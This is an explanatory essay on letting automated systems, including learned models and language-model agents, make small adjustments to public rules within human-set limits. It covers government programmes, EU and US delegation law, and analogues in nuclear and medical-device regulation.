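# Letting AI Systems Make Minor Policy Adjustments While Humans Approve Major Changes

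## What the arrangement is and how far governments have gone

Many public rules contain numbers, such as charges, caps, thresholds or timetables, that need correcting when traffic, prices or technology change. One way to do this is to let an automated system make small corrections within limits that people have set, while people decide on anything larger.

The arrangement is a form of *adaptive regulation*, which is regulation designed from the start to be revised as evidence about its effects comes in. It rests on a *mandate*, the legal or official act that specifies the system's target, the settings it may change and the limits on each change. The *adjustment rule* is the procedure that turns measurements into a new setting. A *minor change* is one that the system may put into force under the mandate without separate approval. A *major change* takes effect only after an authorised person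 or body approves it. A change is minor if the mandate lets the system make it, whatever its size, so a careless mandate can make a change with large consequences minor.

A hypothetical city charges drivers $4.00 to enter its centre. The council wants traffic there to move at 20 to 30 km/h. Slower traffic means the streets are congested, and faster traffic means the charge is probably keeping more drivers away than it needs to. Once a quarter, a system compares the measured speeds with this range and may raise or lower the charge by up to 5%, so the next charge will be between $3.80 and $4.20. The 5% is a *step limit*, the largest single change the mandate allows to a setting, and the quarter is a *cooldown*, the shortest time it allows between two changes to the same setting. The council decides everything else, such as a jump to $4.50, a different target speed, longer charging hours, or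 an exemption for taxis.

### What the system is and what the people do

"AI system" can mean different things here, and the simplest version involves no AI. A fixed formula could raise the road charge by 5% if the average speed over the quarter was below 20 km/h, lower it by 5% if the average was above 30, and otherwise leave it unchanged. Anyone with the speed data can check the result. A model that learns from data would instead use past quarters to estimate how drivers respond to different charges, and pick the charge most likely to bring speeds between 20 and 30 km/h. It might change the charge by only 2%. But a driver cannot check its calculations by hand, and its behaviour may change when engineers retrain it on new data.

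A language-model agent is another kind of system. It uses a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, to work through a task in several steps. It might read the traffic reports, the complaints and the bylaw, then draft an amendment that exempts delivery vans before seven in the morning.

A 5% cap works equally well on a formula and a learned model, because both produce a number, and a few lines of ordinary code can reject any number outside $3.80 to $4.20. Changes to legal text can't be capped this way, because changing a single word, such as "shall" to "may", can remove a duty altogether. The cap would work on a language-model agent if a city restricted it to choosing a number, but somebody has to read any text the agent writes.

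People can also be involved at different stages. If they approve each change before it takes effect, every change is major and the system is only an adviser. They can instead hold a veto, so that a new charge takes effect after a set period, such as fourteen days, unless a council officer stops it. A change that goes through because nobody used the veto still counts as minor, since nobody approved it. People can also set limits in advance, let the system act, and review the results afterwards. The hypothetical city does this for changes of up to 5% and requires prior approval for all other changes.

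### Planned adaptation

The idea of building revision into a rule is older than these AI systems. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveyed how often US agencies revisit old rules when knowledge improves. It reserved the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that commit in advance to re-evaluating an existing policy from scratch and systematically gather new facts for that re-evaluation.

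Presidents from Carter to Clinton told agencies to review their existing rules. McCray and colleagues assembled 32 federal initiatives, most of them in environment, health and safety. They excluded over half because they could not verify that anyone had carried them out, or because the initiatives affected only reporting and procedure. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept one. Of the remaining initiatives, a few had changed rules without gathering new evidence, while others had gathered evidence and changed nothing. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published a series of studies of its past safety rules, but its staff knew of no case where the agency had used them to adjust those rules.

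That left five programmes:

- the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) reviews of national air-quality standards, which Congress required every five years;
- aviation safety, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes to the Federal Aviation Administration;
- the Food and Drug Administration's monitoring of medicines after approval, which McCray and colleagues call a weak form;
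- the National Academies' updates of recommended nutrient levels for people;
- the National Academies' updates of nutrient requirements for animals.

The air-quality programme is the most developed, and its history shows what automation could and could not take over. Regulators first worried about visible black smoke and measured all suspended particles together. When studies showed that smaller particles did most of the harm, the EPA moved the standard to particles under 10 micrometres, and later added limits at 2.5. An adjustment rule tied to the original measure could have tightened or loosened the limit for decades without revealing that it was the wrong thing to measure. The equivalent in the road-charge example is a finding that average speed is a poor guide to what the city wants, which is a matter for the council.

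In all five programmes, one body also assesses the evidence and a different one decides what to do with the rule. The accident investigators were part of the Department of Transportation until Congress made them independent with a 1975 law. Before that, cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft, and critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the investigators' recommendations. An automated adjuster combines the two jobs, at least for minor changes, because it both reads the measurements and changes the setting. The protection that separation gave therefore has to come from the system's mandate, in which people decide beforehand which measurements count and how far the system may respond to them.

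McCray and colleagues offer conjectures, drawn partly from talking to officials, about why such programmes are so rare. A rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, and it seems unfair to make firms comply with it. Agencies fear appearing to give in to pressure, and their budgets for analysis barely cover new rules. Outside groups fight hard over new rules but show little interest in reopening old ones, and firms may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that disrupts their plans. Existing planned adaptation mostly originated outside the agency.

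### The case for automating the small changes

Work from a decade later suggests that little had changed. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener counted at least 40 US statutes that call for repeated reviews of rules, about half of them at a stated interval such as every five years, in *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review). Agencies carry out these reviews inconsistently. Even the EPA's air-quality reviews, which both studies treat as a success, have a history of missed deadlines, and McCray and colleagues found that several began only after lawsuits and court orders.

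Procedure adds delay even when an agency wants to act. The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 17* (2026) provides a fast track for rule changes expected to be uncontroversial. The attorney general's office first checks the agency's legal authority. The planning department then has 10 days to decide whether the change qualifies for the fast track and another 30 to analyse it. A cabinet secretary has 14 more days, and then the governor or her designee decides. The stages with deadlines alone can take 54 days. A charge that needed correcting every quarter could therefore spend more than half of each quarter under review, and the standard route is longer.

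Bennear and Wiener suggest reviewing policies more often where circumstances change fast and there is much to learn, and less often where each review costs a lot. Automation lowers that cost. Once a city has sensors on its roads, comparing average speed with a target range takes very little staff time, so quarterly corrections become reasonable even though quarterly council debates would not be. Automation also removes the temptation to postpone reviews. Bennear and Wiener found in their interviews that agencies are more likely to do a review when a statute sets a clear interval, and a system that runs every quarter also sets a very clear interval.

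But in their account, a review also burdens society, and people who have to live with a rule that keeps changing bear some of that burden. Automation doesn't reduce it and could easily add to it. The step limit helps somewhat, because a delivery firm in the hypothetical city knows that next quarter's charge will be within 20 cents of this quarter's unless the council intervenes. The surveys give good support to the complaint that rules become outdated, but much less to automated adjustment as a remedy, because neither survey studied it.

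The successful US programmes use expert judgement to review some of the most consequential rules. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean-air rules accounted for about three quarters of the measured benefits of all US federal regulation, and particulates for some 90% of the clean-air benefits. The case for automation, by contrast, is strongest for numbers that need correcting often and where each correction matters little.

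### What governments do as of late 2026

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious programme of the governments considered here. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved an AI system for legislation and a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build it. The office sits under the Cabinet's General Secretariat, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*. The government announced that the system would speed up the legislative process by up to 70%. In January 2026 the secretariat launched a white paper at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* (2026) lists co-authors from the consultancy PwC and from Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company.

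The plan centres on a "unified regulatory digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's laws linked to court rulings, public services and data on the laws' effects. According to the government's own summary, UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the twin would simulate how laws affect the economy and society and propose amendments. The closest the plan comes to minor changes is "local adjustments" to existing legislation, a phrase that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes in *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. Policymakers would still make these adjustments themselves, though monitoring could inform their decisions on whether to do so.

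The white paper calls the human role "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop", under which humans remain the decision-makers "at every critical point". The government's summary does not define a critical point, and someone could argue that a 2% fee change is not one. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, took a stricter position at Davos, saying that AI may inform decisions, "but responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026).

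None of this is running yet. In October 2026 a ministerial council heard about regulatory intelligence projects still under development, according to *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. On 20 November Al Hammadi said that the government hoped to open the system to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027, according to the newspaper Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The system would find gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review. The 70% gain was still a target, nineteen months after the Cabinet announced it. In September the Cabinet's chair presented a separate tool, the Cabinet AI Advisor, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). It consists of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation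 and make recommendations to ministers.

Another part of the UAE's plans is separate from this arrangement, though the two are easy to confuse. On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a strategy to bring AI agents into 50% of government "operations, services and procedures", according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Al Hammadi's example, reported in Al Bayan, was an agent that processes an application for a trade licence and issues the licence. Such an agent applies a rule to each case and leaves the rule unchanged, however many cases it decides. In the road-charge city, the software that bills a driver $4.00 does the same kind of work, while the system that raises the charge to $4.20 changes the rule for everybody.

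Virginia started early and then withdrew. In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered a pilot in which an AI tool would scan all of the state's regulations and guidance documents. According to the announcement, the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025), the tool would flag regulations that contradict the statute behind them, repeat other regulations or could be shorter. The tool could only recommend changes, and agencies had to make them. The announcement also reported that agencies had already streamlined 26.8% of their regulatory requirements, but that figure predates the pilot, so it isn't evidence that the tool works.

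Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, rescinded his order on 30 June 2026, together with all guidance on the "AI Regulatory Reduction Pilot". Her order gives no reason for ending the pilot. It keeps the requirement that agencies review their regulations every four years, with public comment, a check of legal authority by the attorney general and a determination by the governor or her designee.

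*Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a ProPublica report carried by Salon, describes a US Department of Transportation plan to draft federal transport rules with Google's Gemini, a language model. The report draws on records and interviews with six staff members. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office, in 30 days. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

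Zerzan also said, according to the meeting notes, that the department wanted rules that were "good enough". Mike Horton, the department's former chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules (Wilkins, *Trump Department Responsible for Airline Safety Using AI to Write New Regulations*). The plan speeds up drafting but leaves the White House review in place, and officials remain answerable for the reasons behind any rule they issue. It could, however, put pressure on the reviewers, who would face many more drafts, each written with less human thought.

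A more modest bill is before Congress. Representative Blake Moore of Utah introduced it in the House in January 2026, and it would have the Office of Management and Budget use an AI tool to review federal regulations each year for redundant and outdated rules. The responsible agency would decide whether to act on each rule the tool identified. The sponsors say the aim is not to "make automatic cuts", according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026). Here too, the AI would make recommendations, and the bill as introduced would give it no power to amend or repeal rules.

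None of these programmes lets an AI system change a binding rule without a person's approval. Some other national or local government may do so, but the best-publicised efforts all use AI to advise or draft. They also mostly have it work on text, to which a step limit cannot be applied. The practice closest to the road-charge example is for a public body to write a formula for a number and then follow it, as San Francisco does with its parking meter prices.

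## What the law allows a body to hand over

A public body that wants to set up such a scheme needs to know whether the law lets the legislature leave the choice to that body, and whether it lets the body leave the choice to a machine. Lawyers call both transfers *delegation*. Courts in the European Union and the United States have long experience with delegation from a legislature to an agency, and some with delegation from an agency to a private company, but they developed their rules for human recipients. The road-charge city would also have to check what its own national or state law allows its council to do.

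### Essential elements in EU law

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law can give the European Commission, the EU's executive, power to supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements" through *delegated acts*. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Only the legislature, made up of the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers, can decide the "essential elements" of the subject. The law can allow either body to revoke the power, or to block a delegated act by objecting within a set period.

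The treaty doesn't define "essential". The Court of Justice treats an element as essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature, especially weighing conflicting interests. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), it applied this test to rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders. The Council had adopted the rules as additional measures on border surveillance, but they gave guards powers to stop, board and search ships. The Court annulled them because granting such powers was a political choice and the powers affected fundamental rights.

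Technical decisions can also exceed delegated powers. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled a delegated act on energy labels for vacuum cleaners after the manufacturer Dyson challenged it. The underlying law required the labels to reflect energy consumption during use, but the Commission had chosen a test with an empty dust container. The court held that the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the law. A road-charge system that measured only night-time speeds could exceed its powers in a similar way, even if every change stayed within 5%.

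The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for its developer, if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission may amend this threshold by delegated act as technology changes. It may also use delegated acts to add to the list of high-risk uses, but only within areas the Act already names, such as education and employment, and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and they can extend the period by another three. People make all these changes, and each one is major in the sense used here because the Commission has to adopt it.

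Some changes are too fundamental for a delegated act. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, describes how the AI Act's first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. This scheme stopped making sense after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because the same model could help with a diagnosis, write a story or produce software. Parliament added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Schrepel argues that this was possible only because the Act had not yet passed, and that no flexible reading of the original categories would have been enough. An automated system could have adjusted a threshold in the 2021 draft but not replaced its categories.

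The Commission might face two legal obstacles if it let a model reset the AI Act's 10^25 threshold every quarter. In *Meroni* (1958), a case about a scrap metal levy that private bodies administered, the Court of Justice allowed an authority to delegate clearly defined executive powers under supervision, but not wide discretion. *Meroni* applies only by analogy to software that the Commission runs itself, because the software isn't an outside body. Parliament and the Council's right to object looks like a more direct obstacle. They could block the delegated act that installed the model, but not each later threshold. This problem would largely disappear if the legislature wrote an updating formula into the Act itself, because the legislature would then have made the choice.

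### The American limits

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Congress may still leave discretion to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle", a phrase from a 1928 tariff case, *J. W. Hampton*. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), judges check whether Congress made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, and whether its standards allow courts and the public to tell if the agency has obeyed. Congress must give more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for a narrow technical matter. Judges have almost always found the guidance sufficient.

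Two Supreme Court cases about the coal industry show the limits on giving government power to private parties. In *Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry, whose interests often conflicted with theirs. In *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940), it upheld a replacement under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency decided whether to approve, reject or modify them.

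### A quarterly charge before the Supreme Court

*Consumers' Research* concerned the percentage of revenue that telecommunications carriers pay into the Universal Service Fund. The fund subsidises communications services for people with low incomes, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals, and carriers may pass the cost on to customers. Every three months, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculates the percentage by dividing the fund's projected expenses for the quarter by the carriers' projected revenue. If the result is 25%, a carrier that expects $100 million in revenue owes $25 million.

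A private non-profit company owned by an association of carriers works out the figures. It estimates the expenses at least 60 days before the quarter starts and adds up the carriers' own revenue forecasts at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews these projections and may revise them, then sets and publishes the percentage. It can still change its decision during the next 14 days. If it does nothing, the percentage is "deemed approved" under its regulations and takes effect.

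In December 2021 the FCC proposed 25.2% for the coming quarter. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, asked for 0% within the 14 days, arguing that the whole scheme was unconstitutional. The FCC took no action, and 25.2% took effect. A federal appeals court later sided with the challengers. It had doubts about both Congress's grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on the company, but ruled only that the two together were unlawful.

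The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, found enough guidance in the statute's requirement that contributions be "sufficient" for the subsidy programmes. The FCC must collect as much as the programmes need but no more, and the statute limits whom they serve and what kinds of service they cover. The challengers wanted every law that raises revenue to contain a numerical cap or a fixed rate. The majority answered that the Court had already twice rejected a special rule for taxes, and that a cap could be set too high to constrain anything.

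The majority followed *Sunshine Anthracite* on the private company. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC whenever the rules are unclear. If anyone harmed by the company's actions appeals, the FCC reviews those actions afresh. The majority also rejected the appeals court's combination theory. It reasoned that Congress's grant of power to the agency and the agency's use of an outsider raise different problems, so a scheme that passes both tests does not fail because it came close to failing each.

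The challengers read "deemed approved" to mean that the company's projections became law without the FCC's formal approval. The majority replied that by the time the 14 days began, the FCC had already reviewed the projections, set the percentage and published it, so if it did nothing during that period, it only passed up an extra chance to reconsider.

If the road-charge city relies on a fourteen-day veto, nobody decides anything before the fourteen days start, and a charge can take effect simply because nobody objects. The ruling supports that design much less than its wording first suggests. To copy the FCC, the city would need an official to review and adopt the proposed charge before the fourteen days start.

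The official would not have to disagree with the system often. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the projections, but the majority held that how often the FCC revised them doesn't matter legally. It was enough that the projections could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". A low revision rate could mean that the FCC wasn't paying attention, that the company had discussed its figures with the FCC beforehand, or that the company's task left little to dispute. An approval can therefore satisfy this doctrine even if the official gives it very little thought.

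Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, thought that Congress's grant of power to the FCC was already unconstitutional, so he did not decide the question about the private company. He considered the contributions taxes, and thought that Congress must set a tax's rate, or perhaps a cap on it. He noted that the percentage had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025, partly because telephone revenue had shrunk. He contrasted this with the 1928 tariff case, in which Congress had set a duty of four cents a pound and let the president adjust it by up to 50%, and only to equalise differences in production costs.

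The majority denied that the 1928 decision had depended on the numbers, so numerical limits remain optional under the US test. Such limits would still make a scheme easier to defend before judges who share Gorsuch's view, but a limit on the size of each step might not be enough for those judges. Forty consecutive quarterly increases of 5% would raise the city's charge from $4.00 to about $28, and only a limit on the total change would prevent that.

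Two concurring opinions show that the law could still change. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against delegation to private parties. Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw a harder question when Congress delegates power to an independent agency, which the president does not control.

### Can an algorithm make rules?

*Consumers' Research* was about handing power to a company that employs people. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) had already considered handing it to a machine-learning system. They set aside most uses as legally unremarkable, including systems that inform officials or decide where to send inspectors. The difficult case is a system whose output becomes the rule. Los Angeles's traffic lights were a simple example, since no official decides when a particular light turns red, yet the light sets the rule for drivers there.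 A more ambitious system might adjust a stock exchange's trading limits in real time.

Their argument begins with the *objective function* that a machine-learning system needs, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. Courts have upheld statutes that told agencies only to act in the "public interest", so Coglianese and Lehr conclude that a measurable goal must be intelligible enough. The argument is stronger when the legislature sets the goal than when the statute is vague and the agency's programmers supply the precision, because under *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) an agency cannot cure an unlawful grant of power by adopting its own limits. This objection will rarely decide a case, though, because American courts seldom find a grant too vague.

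Coglianese and Lehr next argue that an algorithm lacks the self-interest that made the coal producers such objectionable rule-makers, because it has no profits to protect and optimises what officials tell it to. But the firm that builds it may well have that self-interest. A contractor that tuned the model and earned a share of the road-charge revenue would have a financial interest in the rules, as the coal producers did. Coglianese and Lehr partly anticipate this, since their premise holds only as long as authorised officials specify the objective.

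Human control is the premise that matters most for minor changes. Officials can reject an output, alter the system or switch it off, and if each rule needs an official's signature, officials plainly make the final decision. Coglianese and Lehr concede that nobody can supervise a system that changes rules within seconds. They think correcting it afterwards will usually be enough, though they accept that it sometimes may not be.

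The 2025 ruling only partly supports letting AI systems make minor changes on their own. The majority relied on the fact that no figure could take effect without the FCC's approval, whereas these minor changes take effect without human approval. But the FCC was dealing with an outside company, and a city that runs its own software hands nothing to an outsider. The system's speed also matters, because an officer has weeks to react to a road charge that changes once a quarter but no time in electronic trading.

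Coglianese and Lehr also describe algorithms as measurement tools. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court let the FCC rely on a private firm, Arbitron, to measure radio audiences when applying limits on station ownership. Coglianese and Lehr see little difference between this and a food regulator using thermometers to work out the temperature at which fish should be kept, since in both cases the instrument supplies a reading and the agency's rule determines what follows from it.

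This is the weakest part of the argument. A thermometer measures temperature, but someone has to decide which temperature is safe. The court let the FCC use Arbitron's figures because the FCC remained the "sole arbiter" of the public interest. A model that estimates how many drivers a $4.10 charge would deter is measuring. If it then puts the charge into force, it has also made a decision, and the mandate must give it the legal authority to make it.

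The wording of the statute can also be an obstacle, since a law may give a power to "the Secretary" or "the Administrator" without mentioning machines. Coglianese and Lehr reply that such officials have always relied on instruments and subordinates while keeping the power to overrule them. Writing in 2017, they added that courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but warned that this might change. *Loper Bright* ended that deference in 2024. An agency therefore faces less legal risk if the legislature expressly authorises automated adjustment.

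Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, remained optimistic that a highly automated government could meet the established principles of administrative law. But he and Lehr had noted in 2017 that judges had not yet considered automated rulemaking. Their argument relies on analogies, which fit some systems better than others.

### Who has made the policy choice

With the fixed formula, the council has made all of the policy, because it chose both the speeds that trigger a change and the size of the change. The software does arithmetic, much as the private company does when it adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts. A court has little reason to treat this as handing policymaking to a machine.

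When more than one charge would meet the target, a learned model's objective function determines which one it sets. Suppose that charges of $3.90 and $4.10 would both keep traffic between 20 and 30 km/h. The lower one costs drivers less and the higher one raises more money. The council has made the choice if its mandate requires the lowest charge that meets the target, but if a programmer added a term for revenue, the programmer has made it, and the council may not know. The conflict between drivers' costs and revenue is also the sort that the legislature should settle under EU law.

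Coglianese and Lehr suggest that American courts might scrutinize a system more closely if junior staff alone had specified its goals. They draw on a 2001 proposal by David Barron and Kagan, before either was a judge, that courts should defer more to decisions for which an agency's leaders take personal responsibility. Courts no longer apply the form of deference Barron and Kagan had in mind, but it is still good practice for the people with legal authority to adopt the objective function and the limits themselves.

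Coglianese and Lehr's 2017 argument fits a language-model agent worst, because they assumed that algorithms could not write the substance of a rule from nothing. People would have to supply the possible rules, and the system would choose among them. But an agent can draft an exemption for delivery vans that nobody at the city had considered. The exemption relieves one group and may leave other drivers with a higher charge, and no person has made that choice until someone with authority adopts the text. The agent can lawfully propose rules, as the coal boards in *Sunshine Anthracite* proposed prices for an agency to accept or refuse.

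If the city lets the agent choose only a number between $3.80 and $4.20, its legal position is better, since the council has at least accepted every value in that range. But the agent follows instructions in ordinary language rather than an objective function the city wrote, so the argument from a precise goal doesn't apply. The city would have to defend the scheme mainly by pointing to its limits.

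### When a new number needs a new rule

US federal agencies normally make rules by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and then issuing a final version, a procedure called notice and comment. They generally have to amend rules the same way. If every quarterly adjustment had to go through this procedure, automation would save very little time. Lee argues in *Beyond APA Section 553* that the procedure gives agencies information before a rule takes effect but no built-in way to learn from what happens afterwards. Lee proposes designing rules from the start to change in response to new information.

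Whether that avoids repeated rulemaking depends on what the original rule contains, as Coglianese and Lehr explain in a footnote. If the rule states the result, such as "the charge is $4.00", then $4.10 is a new rule, even if the agency only ran the same algorithm on new data. The agency could skip the usual procedure only for good cause, which would be easier to show in a fast-moving market than for a quarterly road charge. Similarly, the AI Act states its threshold as a number, and each new value requires a delegated act.

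The rule can instead provide that an algorithm will keep setting the charge. Coglianese and Lehr think the agency would then probably not need a new rulemaking when the algorithm updates, but they add that this form of rule might not satisfy the duties to give reasons and be transparent, which are discussed later with court review.

A regulation contains the formula for the FCC's percentage, and the FCC announces each quarter's result in a public notice. New projections change the result without changing the regulation. The contributions currently leave out the carriers' broadband revenue. Including it, as some people have proposed, would change which revenue counts and who bears the cost, so the FCC would have to amend its rules.

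A practical way to tell whether a rule has been changed or just applied is to give the old and new versions of the system the same measurements. If the charges differ, the rule has changed. Running new speed data through the city's formula only applies the rule, while raising the lower end of the target from 20 to 25 km/h changes it, because a quarter with an average speed of 22 km/h would now lead to a higher charge.

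Retraining a learned model can also change the charge for the same speeds. The city could treat retraining as an application of the published rule if the rule specified the training data, method and schedule, since anyone could then check that the city had followed them. Without such terms, retraining looks like an amendment that nobody adopted. The same applies when a supplier replaces the model underlying a language-model agent, and the city may not choose the date of that change.

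## Deciding which changes count as minor

The mandate determines which changes are minor, so the people writing it need a way to tell which ones they can safely leave to the AI. Size is the obvious test because software can check it.

Suppose that 60,000 drivers pay the $4.00 road charge on each of 250 working days a year, and 300 disabled drivers are exempt. A 4% rise would cost each paying driver 16 cents a day, or $40 a year, and raise $2.4 million a year. Ending the exemption would raise only $300,000 a year but cost each disabled driver $1,000. The 4% rise is eight times larger when measured by the money raised, but ending the exemption is 25 times larger when measured by what each affected person loses.

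A size test can also miss where a change happens. Ireland once required an environmental assessment of peat extraction only for areas of 50 hectares or more. Companies mechanised and intensified extraction on smaller sites, valuable bogs disappeared, and no peat project ever went through an assessment. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that a country must consider a project's nature and location as well as its size when setting such thresholds.

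### Five other tests

The best measure of a change's effect on people is the most that any one person could lose, because the average loss can be small even when a few people lose a lot. Whether people can avoid the loss also matters. A commuter may be able to take the bus, while a patient with a fixed treatment time may have to drive.

Some effects are harder to reverse than others. The city can refund a charge that turns out to be too high, but it can't restore a medical appointment that somebody skipped because of it. Reversibility matters more here than in ordinary rulemaking, because the system acts first and people review the results later.

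The size of a change does not determine who gains and who loses. A 4% rise adds the same 16 cents to every paying driver's charge, but moving the edge of the charging zone puts a new cost on the people who use one street. Average speed does not show who is paying, so a system could meet its target while shifting the cost onto one group.

Some changes settle a dispute about values. More traffic data could show whether charging $4.16 is enough to get cars moving, but not whether disabled drivers ought to pay. If two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about a change, the council should decide it. EU law reserves decisions on "essential elements" for the legislature for much the same reason.

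The last test is whether the change alters the system's own target, data or limits. A system that could raise its own 5% cap could turn any major change to the charge into a minor one. The test includes data because the city's formula depends on measured speeds, and measuring them differently can change the charge on the same streets.

A change should count as major if it clearly fails any one of these tests. If the city averaged them instead, an easily reversible change could pass even though it took $1,000 a year from a few hundred people. But hardly any change passes perfectly, since even $40 a year matters more to a cleaner than to a lawyer, so the council has to decide how much unevenness to accept. It can do this once for each setting, when it writes the mandate. The system then has a short list of settings it may change, and anything not on the list is major, so neither the software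 nor the staff who run it have to apply the five tests to each adjustment.

### What a nuclear plant may change on its own

US nuclear plants have long worked with a line of this kind. Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the evidence that it is safe. The rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 lets the operator change the plant or procedures described there without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), provided that the technical specifications in its licence stay the same. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, the operator must first obtain a licence amendment if the change would do any of eight things:

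- cause "more than a minimal increase" in how often an accident already covered by the report occurs;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
- create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover;
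- create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation that the report uses to establish the plant's design basis or safety.

None of the eight criteria is about the physical size of the change, so replacing a large pump might not need approval, while changing one valve setting might. The eighth resembles the test about a system's own data and limits. An operator that was free to choose a more lenient way of calculating risk could make almost any change look minimal. The rule therefore lets operators alter elements of a method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and switch to another method only if the NRC has approved it for the purpose.

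The rule doesn't define "minimal". In 1999 the NRC's staff proposed treating an increase in the consequences of an accident as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory guideline, with a stricter cap in some cases. For example, if the calculated radiation dose were 5 units and the guideline 25, the gap would be 20 and the plant could add up to 2 units. An advisory committee told the NRC that the 10% figure lacked sufficient justification, even though staff and industry both agreed to it. The committee also wanted more discussion of how to manage incremental changes, since a plant could use the allowance repeatedly.

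To give operators more freedom, the NRC proposed in July 2026 letting them use calculated risk to show that a change raises the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions by no more than a minimal amount. The calculations would cover how often the reactor core could suffer damage and how often a large, early release of radioactivity could follow. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would also let operators change some methods of evaluation without prior approval if they follow an NRC-approved programme for checking models. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to put a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

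Using calculated risk could make decisions more consistent, which was also the purpose of the 1999 version of the rule. But the operator would calculate the risk with its own model. The proposal limits the danger of relying on that model by requiring one that the NRC has already found acceptable in an earlier application, and by requiring the plant to keep its safety margins and layers of protection.

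### Approving updates to medical AI in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a problem closer to the road-charge city's, because manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices want to keep retraining their models. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. However, if a manufacturer includes a *predetermined change control plan* in an earlier application and the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which reissues guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024.

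Under the December 2024 text, a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and includes pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific, testable changes, all of which must keep the device within its intended use. The plan should also state whether software will make the changes automatically, and the FDA suggests setting boundaries for automatic changes. If a new version misses its pass mark because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.

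The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device will generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek to have it seized. Changes to the plan generally require a new application too, so a manufacturer can't expand the range of permitted changes on its own.

One of the FDA's examples is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. Its plan lets the manufacturer extend the software to phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, once tests show that it performs equally well on them. Adding a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients to use would require a new application. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.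 The manufacturer needs a new application because the way of judging success has changed.

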